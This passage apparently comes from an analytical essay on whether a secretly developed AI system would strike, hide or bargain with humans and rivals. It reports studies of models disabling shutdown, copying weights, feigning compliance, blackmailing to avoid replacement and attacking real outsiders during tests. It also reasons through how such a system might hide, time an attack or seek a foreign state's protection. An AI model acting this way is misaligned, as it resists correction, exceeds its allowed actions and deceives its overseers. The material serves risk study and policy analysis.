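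A calculation over two equal periods shows how this can defeat a bargain that would benefit everyone. Suppose humans and an AI system are dividing a prize worth 1 in each period. Humans would win a war now with a chance of 0.8, and the winner would take the prize in both periods. War costs each side 0.1 per period, so war now is worth

2 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 1.4 to humans

2 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.2 to the AI

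If humans keep the peace, they can get at most the whole of the first prize, which is worth 1. Suppose the AI's chance of winning then rises to 0.8. It could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting in the second period, so it will not accept less, and humans can keep at most 0.3 of the second prize. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 to humans, which is less than they expect to get by attacking now, so they attack.

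The AI would promise humans half of the second prize. Humans would then get 1.5 and the AI 0.5, and both would do better than in a war. But once the AI was stronger, it could demand 0.7, and humans know this in advance.

Now suppose something caps the AI's later chance of winning at 0.6. The AI can then demand only 0.5, so peace is worth up to 1.5 to humans and the bargain can hold.

| AI's later chance of winning | Most that humans can get from peace | Least, if they keep the whole first prize |
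|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The last column shows what happens if the AI drives the hardest possible bargain in the second period and leaves humans only what they could get by fighting. A cap of 0.6 makes peace possible, but humans might still attack if they expect to bargain badly. A cap of 0.5 guarantees them at least the 1.4 they could get from war.

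A cap can therefore prevent war without freezing the AI's ability. In this example, the AI's chance can still rise from 0.2 to 0.5. The cap has to be tighter if the future matters more than the present. As the second period gets much longer than the first, the highest cap that allows any bargain falls from 0.7 towards 0.4.

Goldstein recommends limiting how fast AI abilities grow, especially by restricting the use of AI to improve AI. He cites later work in which Fearon suggests that rational opponents may be able to keep adjusting a bargain while power shifts gradually. They have no chance to do this when power shifts suddenly.

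Agreeing on a cap is difficult because the agreement changes the balance of power. Goldstein compares disputes over an AI's off-switch, or its right to improve itself, to a dispute over the Golan Heights, high ground that strengthens whoever holds it. Similarly, the most obvious thing to offer a system running on 64 chips is more chips, which would make it stronger. People also cannot cap a system they don't know about, and a system that accepted a cap could fall behind a hidden rival that had not.

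The calculation also looks much worse for a system that people find early. Suppose people could switch off the laboratory's system now with a 0.99 chance of success and without any loss to themselves. Attacking would be worth 1.98 to them, and they would keep the peace only if they expected the system's later chance of winning to be 0.12 or less. This gives the system another reason to hide, even though its growing strength would make people want to attack. To give people a reason not to attack, it needs to offer something they could not get by switching it off.

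### Cheap wants and credible offers

So far the AI has valued each share of the prize in proportion to its size. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered how its decision depends on what it wants. He compared the value that an AI expects from cooperating with the value of a successful attack and the value of a failed one. If these are C, S and F, and p is the chance of success, the AI attacks when

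pS + (1 − p)F > C

or when p is greater than (C − F) ÷ (S − F). The numbers below are invented.

| System | C | S | F | Attacks if its chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants as much compute as possible | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 1% |
| Has wants that people can satisfy cheaply | 90 | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| Has the same wants but expects people to keep only half their promises | 45 | 100 | 0 | 45% |
| Expects deletion even if it cooperates | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

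Shulman argued that the usual reasoning about instrumental drives applies less well to an AI that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of doing so. Such an AI is less likely to succeed and has less reason to try. If nobody can build reliably safe systems, people could still reduce the danger by building systems whose goals take few resources to satisfy and by making them credible offers.

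Both remedies depend on other people's choices and abilities. The twelve might try to train easily satisfied wants into their system and end up with different ones, as happened to the researchers whose agent learned to collect keys. They could also promise the system a tenth of their future profits and delete it the next day. It would have no legal recourse, because the law treats it as their property.

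### Contracts with a machine

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes changing the law to let capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them. Corporations already have these rights, and the proposal does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

The argument starts with a game in which humans and AI systems can each attack or ignore the other. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Like the two-player first-strike table, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because an AI that already expects to be deleted has nothing more to lose.

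A right against deletion might not help either, since it benefits the AI only at humans' expense. Suppose a lone attacker gets 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans who dominate an obedient AI would have to give up at least 1,000 of that 3,999 to make obedience worth as much to the AI as rebellion. They would keep at most 2,999, less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone.

Contracts can benefit both sides. No court could enforce an agreement never to fight, because a successful attacker would control the court or have destroyed it. But courts can enforce small trades, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could have gained from an attack.

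Salib and Goldstein don't consider that the trading might stop, and say that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That holds only if the discount is small. If each trade has a chance r of being the last, the expected total is 3 ÷ r, which exceeds 5,000, making trade the better choice, only when r is below 0.06 per cent. If the laboratory's system makes one trade a day and faces the 30 per cent yearly chance of deletion or retraining assumed earlier, the expected total is about 3,070, and attacking remains the better choice however long the trading might last. With a hundred such trades a day, the total would be about 307,000, and trading would be better.

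Trust matters even when trade is worth more than 5,000, because a side that expects an attack should still attack. If future trade is worth 6,000, a side should cooperate only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to cooperate. At 10,000, the threshold falls to about 17 per cent. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights before AI systems become dangerous, because making that sacrifice early would signal that people mean to keep to the arrangement.

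There is also evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general mechanism, but they come from groups of people, and an AI's abilities might grow much faster than theirs, perhaps doubling in a month.

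### What people could sell, and what the AI could buy

One objection to AI rights is that people may soon have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring somebody who is worse than you at a job. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her tax return in half an hour, but she would give up $500 in earnings. An accountant who needs an hour charges $300, so she saves $200 by hiring him.

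An AI short of chips might likewise pay people to look after its machines. But an AI short of energy would have no such reason to bargain with people, because they use energy too. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would do better to take the power supply and let people die.

Another objection is that an AI with these rights could spend its earnings on chips or weapons until it no longer needed to trade, and then attack. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as reporting how the AI uses its compute and not improving itself without human oversight. They would not give it general rights to privacy or to copy itself.

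Salib and Goldstein conclude that rights are still more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it, because a moderately powerful AI without rights would almost certainly attack. This depends on the payoffs they chose. By Shulman's rule, many weak systems would prefer to cooperate, and money might give one of them the means to attack successfully. Salib and Goldstein reply that a system which needs only money to become dangerous is not really weak, since it could get money without rights. That is plausible for a system that can persuade people or break into computers, but earning money legally is easier and attracts less suspicion.

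The proposal would make disclosure more attractive to the laboratory's system. Under present law, the twelve could still delete it after it revealed itself. With the rights, it could rent chips in its own name and sue a rival instead of attacking it. But the duties would require it to give up much of its secrecy, and legislators could not pass such a law within the month the system emerged. Until the law passed, the system could trade only through people it trusted, such as the twelve.

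### Changing goals to keep a promise

AI systems might be able to make promises credible without a court. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AI might change its own goals to make others trust it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Miller et al. argue that the strong form of this thesis fails because, in some environments, an intelligent system would have good reason to adopt different goals.

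In one of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each changes its goal to give equal weight to both products. If they fought instead, on equal terms, and destroyed a fifth of their resources, each could expect 40 per cent of the original resources to go to its product. The alliance gives each product 50 per cent. Neither has a reason to betray the alliance later, because each now values what the other makes.

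A system usually has reason to keep its present goal, but here the paperclip maximiser expects that changing its goal will produce more paperclips. The change is worthwhile only if other agents' behaviour matters to the maximiser and they can at least partly observe its goals.

The exchange can turn out very badly by the standard of the original goal. In the same example, a third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips threatens the allies with war unless they adopt its goals. Under their new, mixed goal, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips, so they agree. After two voluntary changes, the former paperclip maximiser now wants to eliminate paperclips. To prevent this, it should have ruled out any later change that would be a loss under its original goal.

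A partner also has to worry about fraud. A system could hide a program that will later restore its old goals, and then sincerely change them. Miller and colleagues suggest that AI systems could submit their code to a program that reveals their goals and nothing else. This check would be difficult for a system whose goals came from training, because its code may contain no readable statement of them.

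The ability to make credible commitments can even prevent a bargain. If one of two agents dividing $100 has bound itself to accept no less than $80, the other will probably settle for $20. If both have made the same commitment, they get nothing.

A reputation for honesty can hurt a weak system too. Miller and colleagues describe an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the AI can lie, an attacker learns nothing from its statements and only raids the fields. If everyone knows that the AI cannot lie, it will say so when the castle is strong, so the attacker takes silence as a sign of weakness and destroys the castle. Suppose the AI loses 10 in a raid and 100 if the castle is destroyed. The AI that can lie always loses 10, while the honest one loses 50 on average. If the laboratory's system were known to be unable to lie and refused to say how many chips it had,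 a rival would guess that it had few.

The system cannot make any of these deals with a rival that it cannot find or that does not yet exist. At most, it could bargain with people who might build one. It could hire a university group or pay the group to work on something else, but the offer might reveal that the group's idea was valuable.

### Who gets left out

AI systems that can bargain with each other might have less reason to bargain with people. Suppose humans and two AI systems, A and B, are competing for a prize of 100, and any two of them can defeat the third. A and B could split the prize equally and leave humans nothing. Humans could offer B 60 to change sides, but A could then offer it 70. Because someone can always improve on the current offer, the outcome depends largely on whose promises B believes.

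AI systems may be better than people at making promises that other AI systems can trust, if they can change their goals and show each other the result. People cannot rewrite their goals, and a new government may abandon an old promise. But people have courts and a long record of trade, while two AI systems that have only recently met may have no way to inspect each other. In that case, one of them might find people the safer partner.

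Harsher competition among AIs would be worse for people. Miller and colleagues imagine many AI systems with the same technology, all barely surviving. Each can gain a small advantage by giving up a little of its original goal to become a better ally or a more frightening enemy. Unless they can agree to limit the competition, the survivors end up with almost identical goals. An AI could then lose even the slight concern for people that might have led it to spare them. But Miller and colleagues also suggest that an AI that expects to meet its equals later may treat life on Earth well, because those equals could take this as evidence of how it would treat them.

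### When the weaker side has nothing to offer

Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems of broadly human-level power. He thinks models of strategic conflict are of little use once one side is vastly stronger, just as they are no use for understanding people who step on anthills. If an AI had a 99.9 per cent chance of winning and the fight would destroy 0.1 per cent of the prize, it would expect 99.8 per cent from fighting. It would therefore offer people at most 0.2 per cent. They might live well on that share of a very large prize, but they could not stop the AI from taking it back later.

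The other ways of making a bargain hold also weaken when an AI is far stronger than everyone else. Such an AI has no reason to change its goals to win their trust, and Salib and Goldstein accept that contracts will not restrain a system that has nothing to fear from people and nothing to buy from them.

The laboratory's system could pass very quickly through the range of ability in which bargaining works. At first, people could switch it off so easily that it would have little to bargain with, and after a further jump in ability it might no longer need their agreement. Ten years in this range would give people time to test the system's promises and build up trade, but it might cross the range in a few weeks and never make an offer, unless the limits of its 64 chips slowed it down.

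## How today's AI systems behave in comparable tests

The laboratory's system would choose between striking, waiting and bargaining based on its goals and its estimate of the odds. Nobody outside the laboratory can test that system, but researchers have tested language models in partly similar situations. In these tests, models have played nuclear powers, decided whether to attack another player first, and learned that people were about to replace them or shut down another AI. In 2026, some models also broke into real computer systems during security tests, although none was attacking a rival AI.

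### Language models as heads of state

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put language models in charge of eight simulated countries in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). All five models escalated in some way, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, as Payne notes in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026).

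Payne's own experiment used newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six nuclear crises against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to represent an accident.

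At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, but the first use usually came in a conflict that was already escalating, not as a surprise attack. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. In two of these cases, an accident made an already extreme choice worse. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

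| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Share of games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

Deadlines had the largest effect on GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale, which ends at 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. A system that expects a stronger rival by a certain date also has a deadline, so this may be the result most relevant to the laboratory. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the stakes changed along with the time limit. Each figure also comes from a handful of games.

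The models wrote at length about each other's intentions, and often noticed a danger without allowing for it. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 habitually threatened more than it carried out, and predicted a conventional offensive on the final turn. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign instead. In another game, Gemini wrote that this habit might conceal preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. GPT-5.2 struck in that game too. Claude sometimes recognised the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In one game it suggested that each side was mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and chose to de-escalate.

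Payne also found preventive reasoning in every game about a rising and a declining power. This evidence would be stronger if the models had reasoned this way unprompted, but the scenario told the rising side that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that instruction as a reason to press its advantage.

The scoring favoured aggression too. The side that took the more violent action generally gained territory, and a big enough lead in territory won the game. Eight of the 30 options conceded something to the opponent, and no model chose any of them. But the rules did not fully determine how the models played. In one scenario about an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack in a 16-turn game, whereas two copies of GPT-5.2 played the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

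### Attack or do nothing

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, reduced a crisis to the decision to strike first. In each round, two players independently chose to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. The players received a ranking of the outcomes but no numerical payoffs. Attacking a passive opponent was best, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing was worst. This is the same order as in the earlier two-player table.

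Chupilkin tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, one of Anthropic's Sonnet models and one of Google's Gemini models. In the basic version, two players did not know how long the game would last and could not communicate. Each of the other versions changed one feature: a third player, a known end after ten rounds, or public messages. Each model played 20 games of each version, 320 in total. The last column below is calculated from Chupilkin's counts of how many players attacked.

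| Version | Games that ended in an attack | Attacks in the first round | Players who attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 52 of 80 (65%) | 51 | 79 of 160 (49%) |
| Three players | 65 of 80 (81%) | 59 | 149 of 240 (62%) |
| Known end | 80 of 80 (100%) | 60 | 132 of 160 (83%) |
| Public messages | 34 of 80 (43%) | 33 | 41 of 160 (26%) |

Each player was more likely to attack in three-player games, so having more potential attackers doesn't fully explain why more of those games ended in an attack. This fits the earlier argument that additional rivals make waiting less attractive.

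Knowing when the game would end had the strongest effect. In the tenth and last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both players should attack. If both will attack in the tenth round, there is no cooperation to protect in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Several models wrote out this argument. A model's peaceful record in one version was a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Sonnet never attacked in the basic version or the version with messages, and attacks ended only 30 per cent of its three-player games, but all its games with a known end finished in an attack.

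Attacks were less common when players could send messages, but the timing of the attacks makes this weaker evidence for bargaining than it appears. A message became visible to the other player only in the next round, and 33 of the 34 attacks in the version with messages came in the first round, before either player could have read anything. The fall in attacks must therefore have come mostly from the prospect of communicating, or from how the instructions described it. After a peaceful first round, attacks were very rare with or without messages. In one game GPT-5 proposed that either side announce an attack one round in advance, but nothing could have enforced this rule.

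In the basic version, Chupilkin classified 51 per cent of the entries in the models' written reasoning as arguments for cooperation and 28 per cent as arguments for precaution or pre-emption. These percentages make the players look more cooperative than they were, because they count entries rather than players. A peaceful game lasted ten rounds and produced 20 entries, while most of the others produced two, so the 28 peaceful games supplied about 84 per cent of the entries.

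GPT-5 was the most aggressive model, with 96 per cent of its games across the four versions ending in an attack. Its stated reason was that attacking ruled out the worst outcome. That is the textbook answer for a single round with these payoffs, so the experiment partly measures how closely a model follows the textbook. It does not show what the same model would do if attacking alone brought a smaller gain than mutual restraint.

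### Replacement and loyalty

A model may also face a threat to itself, as in Anthropic's 2025 study of what the company called agentic misalignment. The models worked as assistants in fictional companies and learned that they were about to be replaced. Some resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang places this behaviour between pretending to accept new training goals and protecting other models from shutdown.

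The blackmail scenario gave the model damaging information about a manager and few other ways to prevent its replacement. The results show that some models will act against people when a scenario steers them towards it. They are little evidence of how models would treat rival AI systems, because the target was the person responsible for replacing the model, and the model had no way to attack the new system.

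*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study by researchers at two University of California campuses, tested whether eight models would protect another AI from shutdown. In one scenario, described by Toback (2026) in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, a fictional company told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would shut down another AI. All eight models sometimes protected the other AI, although nobody had asked them to. They introduced errors into their work, disabled shutdown procedures, pretended to comply, or tried to copy the other model's weights elsewhere.

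The rate reached a maximum of 99 per cent in some conditions but was typically lower. The models' only information about the other AI was that it existed and how it had behaved towards them. They protected cooperative models more, but still protected some they had identified as uncooperative. They also resisted their own shutdown more when another model was present. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers suggested the models might be imitating human loyalty or might have a general aversion to harming other agents.

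This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI systems were inevitably rivals. But the other AI posed no threat to the model and was not competing with it for anything. The laboratory's system might protect a harmless AI and still attack one that could delete it. The result is more worrying for people who hope that AI systems will restrain each other, because a model that protects another AI from its owners is already cooperating with that AI against them.

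Models can also exploit each other. Payne cites an earlier tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with nearly 32,000 decisions, in which Gemini took advantage of cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative even when this greatly lowered their scores. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 fixed prices in a business test and made excuses for it, although the model had previously described price-fixing as unethical. None of these experiments gave a model both lasting goals of its own and a rival that threatened them.

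### Attacks on real outsiders

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that models in its security tests had acted against people outside the tests. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to compromise a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. According to AISI (2026), this caused no real-world harm. Mythos 5 also tried to mislead other AI assistants to complete its task, though they were not its rivals.

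In October, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the incident in a simulation. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. After 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

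Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm. This is probably the investigation's most useful result for an assessor. The twelve might ask their system what it would do about a rival laboratory and get a thoughtful, peaceful answer, yet the system might behave quite differently twenty hours into a difficult task.

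Anthropic's September assessment covered four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The incidents consisted of seven runs by four models, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of work.

The main faults Anthropic found were that the models pursued their task recklessly and, in their reasoning, tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination with other AI agents and no goals beyond the task. A search that began with about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity.

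One of the models stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but when Anthropic restarted it from various points in the record, it usually continued the attack. In a simulated version of another incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

None of the incidents in AISI's and Anthropic's tests was an attack on a rival AI, so they are poor evidence that AI systems want to eliminate competitors. But they suggest a simpler reason the laboratory's system might harm one. If the twelve told it to be the first to solve some problem, or to obtain more chips, it might wreck another group's work because doing so helped with the task, even if it did not fear the other group or care about its own survival. Unlike a system following a long-term strategy against its rivals, it might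 also make no effort to hide what it had done.

### Models that suspect a test

In 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) reported the figure in December, citing AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and might behave the same way whatever it concluded.

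Anthropic has measured whether such suspicions affect behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites its finding that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. For three other recent Claude models, the figure was between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the model would behave better or worse outside a test.

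Suspecting a test could plausibly make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues found that a model which suspects its alignment is being tested generally does not attack. They think this may partly explain why the newer Claude Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessors. If so, tests make models look safer than they are. Järviniemi and colleagues also left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often.

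Mythos 5 justified its attacks by saying that its targets were simulated. If it sincerely believed this, a test could make a model look more dangerous than it would be in real life. But this may have been an excuse. Anthropic found that making the environment look more real changed the model's behaviour little, and that the model stopped only when it had unmistakable evidence that the environment was real. Reading the model's thoughts would not always show whether it was sincere, since Anthropic says that Mythos 5 does not always state its awareness of tests.

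The crisis games gave the models even less reason to treat the situation as real, since they supplied profiles of invented leaders, a list of moves and a way to win. The results are therefore better evidence of which strategic arguments models can make, and of how rule changes affect their choices, than of how often a system would strike first in a real crisis.

### From language models to a new paradigm

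The laboratory's system would not be a language model, so even reliable evidence about language models might not apply to it. Language models learn from human writing, which includes decades of Cold War strategy. Payne suggests this may explain why they treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Their developers then train them to give answers that people approve of, which may account for GPT-5.2's restraint when it had no deadline. A system that learned from scratch, as Byrnes expects, might have neither influence. It could lack both the models' tendency toward nuclear brinkmanship and their apparent reluctance to let another AI be shut down.

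Some results have a better chance of carrying over. The argument for attacking when a game has a known end depends on the payoffs, so any player that wants the best payoff and can reason several steps ahead might discover it. Recklessness might also appear in any system trained with rewards for completing tasks. However, Anthropic could not trace the biased reasoning behind its incidents to a single cause. The rate did not rise over the course of reward-based training, and more alignment training reduced it. The twelve would have to know that their system needed such training and work out how to provide it using a different learning method.

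A more direct experiment would give a system a long task in an isolated environment and let it discover that another AI project might soon undo its work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) uses a related design, in which a model acts as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company and could sabotage safety research. The new experiment would replace the safety research with a rival project. The system should be able to ignore the project, tell its supervisors, gather information, offer a trade, hide, or sabotage the project. The instructions should not suggest any of these options.

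The researchers would then vary how soon the rival would be ready, whether it was hostile, and whether the system could recover from an attack, changing one fact at a time. They could also vary the rewards, so that a lone attacker did slightly better than under mutual restraint in some runs and slightly worse in others. A system that calculates as Schelling's players do should respond to that change, while one that always attacks would not.

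Some runs should include another project that is harmless. If the system sabotaged harmless projects as often as threatening ones, the cause would be recklessness rather than rivalry. Detecting a difference between sabotage rates of 2 per cent for harmless projects and 10 per cent for threatening ones would take about 140 runs of each kind, for an 80 per cent chance of detection at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Even if the system sabotaged nothing in 140 runs, its true rate could still be about 2 per cent.

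Testing a language model this way would show whether a threat from a rival changes that model's behaviour. The twelve would have to run the experiment on the laboratory's system themselves to learn the same about it, and the system might recognise the test.

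## What governments and other developers could see and do

Governments and other developers would have to find the system before they could test it. In the case of the twelve-person laboratory, they might have only a month to do so before the system passed expert level. If they found it, they would still need a response that worked and did not make matters worse.

### What a small project gives off

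The laboratory's 64 chips and their servers draw about 80 kilowatts, roughly the average demand of 70 American homes. A frontier data centre draws hundreds of megawatts, which grid operators and people studying satellite images can hardly miss. The laboratory has no electricity meter of its own because the chips it rents are in somebody else's building. Records of chip sales identify only the company that rents out the chips.

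A small group's early research may be easier to see. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes researchers working toward strong AI by experimenting with toy models and publishing the results. But he expects the decisive work to look unimportant until shortly before superintelligence, like probabilistic programming today, a niche field with a few applications and some enthusiastic supporters. An analyst might learn more from noticing that a group has stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and inferred that they were working on a bomb. The same silence is weaker evidence when it comes from a group of twelve, because groups that small more often stop publishing when they run out of money.

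An unknown company that proved a famous theorem would once have attracted reporters, but since the autumn of 2026 most people would assume that it had used somebody else's model. The twelve can also avoid this sign by not publishing such a proof. Growth after the jump is harder to hide if the system needs more than 64 chips, because the company would have to get more. An order for 6,000 more from a customer with nothing to sell would look odd, though the system would already be strong by the time the order was placed.

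Chips and power stop being useful clues if Byrnes is right that tens of thousands of actors could train a superintelligence once somebody develops the method. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which he calls "all-but-impossible to track or govern". Suppose 50,000 groups have enough chips and one of them has the dangerous system. A screening method that catches the dangerous group 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others will flag about 500 innocent groups. Any flagged group then has less than one chance in 500 of being the dangerous one.

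Investigators would also have to recognise an unfamiliar algorithm. Byrnes expects the system to keep learning, so testing it might mislead them. It could fail a test and work out the answer a few days later.

### A hidden system inside a large company

A large company cannot easily hide its data centres, but outsiders who can count its chips do not know what runs on them. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both hold models far more powerful than their public ones and had found these stronger models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release the strongest models, and staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

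Internal models may have less protection than public ones. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from AI research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning that companies have often not put safeguards on their internal models.

Much of what these models do is AI research. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, presents a report on the companies' work towards self-improving AI as a rare look inside. Most other figures come from the companies themselves. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's statement that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent five months earlier.

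Outside reviewers can sometimes check such claims. In a November report on Anthropic, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to three times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Anthropic redacted part of the report. AISI's *Technical primer* warns that such speed-ups could outpace people's ability to measure what AI systems can do.

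METR's October review of one section of Anthropic's risk report is an example of how much an invited outsider can establish. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. METR gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

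Reassurance based on an AI's limited abilities stops being valid as those abilities grow. METR published its review about three months after the date it assessed, and at twice the old pace, AI progresses as much in three months as it used to in six. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had at least given METR access, whereas a small group hiding a system from the rest of its company would leave that system out of the risk report.

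### Sabotage as deterrence

A state that suspects a rival of hiding such a system may not want to wait for a review. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose using this suspicion to maintain stability. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, any state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project. They could degrade a training run through a covert cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb a data centre. Rivals would have reason to act because a superintelligence would threaten them whether it obeyed one state or escaped control. If every state understands this, the threat of sabotage should deter them all from trying.

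Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already close to this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that states communicate in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and make what happens inside the centres more transparent.

The threat of sabotage deters a project only if other states can find it, judge how dangerous it is and damage it, and if the people running it know all this. A project in a large data centre can meet these conditions, but the laboratory meets none of them. Nobody has threatened the twelve, because nobody knows they exist. Bombing the laboratory might also fail, since one of them could have a copy of the code at home. Deterrence might lead to more such laboratories, because if states sabotage the projects they can see, a developer with a cheap method has another reason to stay small and quiet.

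For terrorists and small hostile states, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on other measures, such as tracking advanced chips, stopping smugglers and protecting model weights from theft. These measures assume that a dangerous small group needs either a lot of hardware or a model somebody else built, but the laboratory needs neither.

### Would states go to war over AI?

There are precedents for considering an early attack. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States carried out neither attack.

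*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that states would fight a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack, especially a cyberattack, might also fail to eliminate a rival's programme. Bombing data centres might do more, but the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war with the other over an activity that looks harmless.

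The first of these reasons could disappear quickly. Rendall and colleagues think states might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if they saw a rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion. Each side might also overestimate its chances, because AI is harder to count than missiles and a secret cyberattack may already have compromised one side's forces. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the dispute over it already raises fears of war.

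Nuclear deterrence does not protect the laboratory, because its own government can send the police. A foreign government would have to act against twelve civilians in another country, perhaps with one chance in 500 of having found the right people. The laboratory's system could try to gain a state's protection. Rendall and colleagues cite a suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor that an AI might send its source code to foreign governments that have little to lose, with a promise to help them dominate the world.

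### Why a shared disaster may not deter anyone

Developers can also deploy a dangerous system before a rival does. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that once a race is under way, the size of the possible disaster does not affect how cautious developers are.

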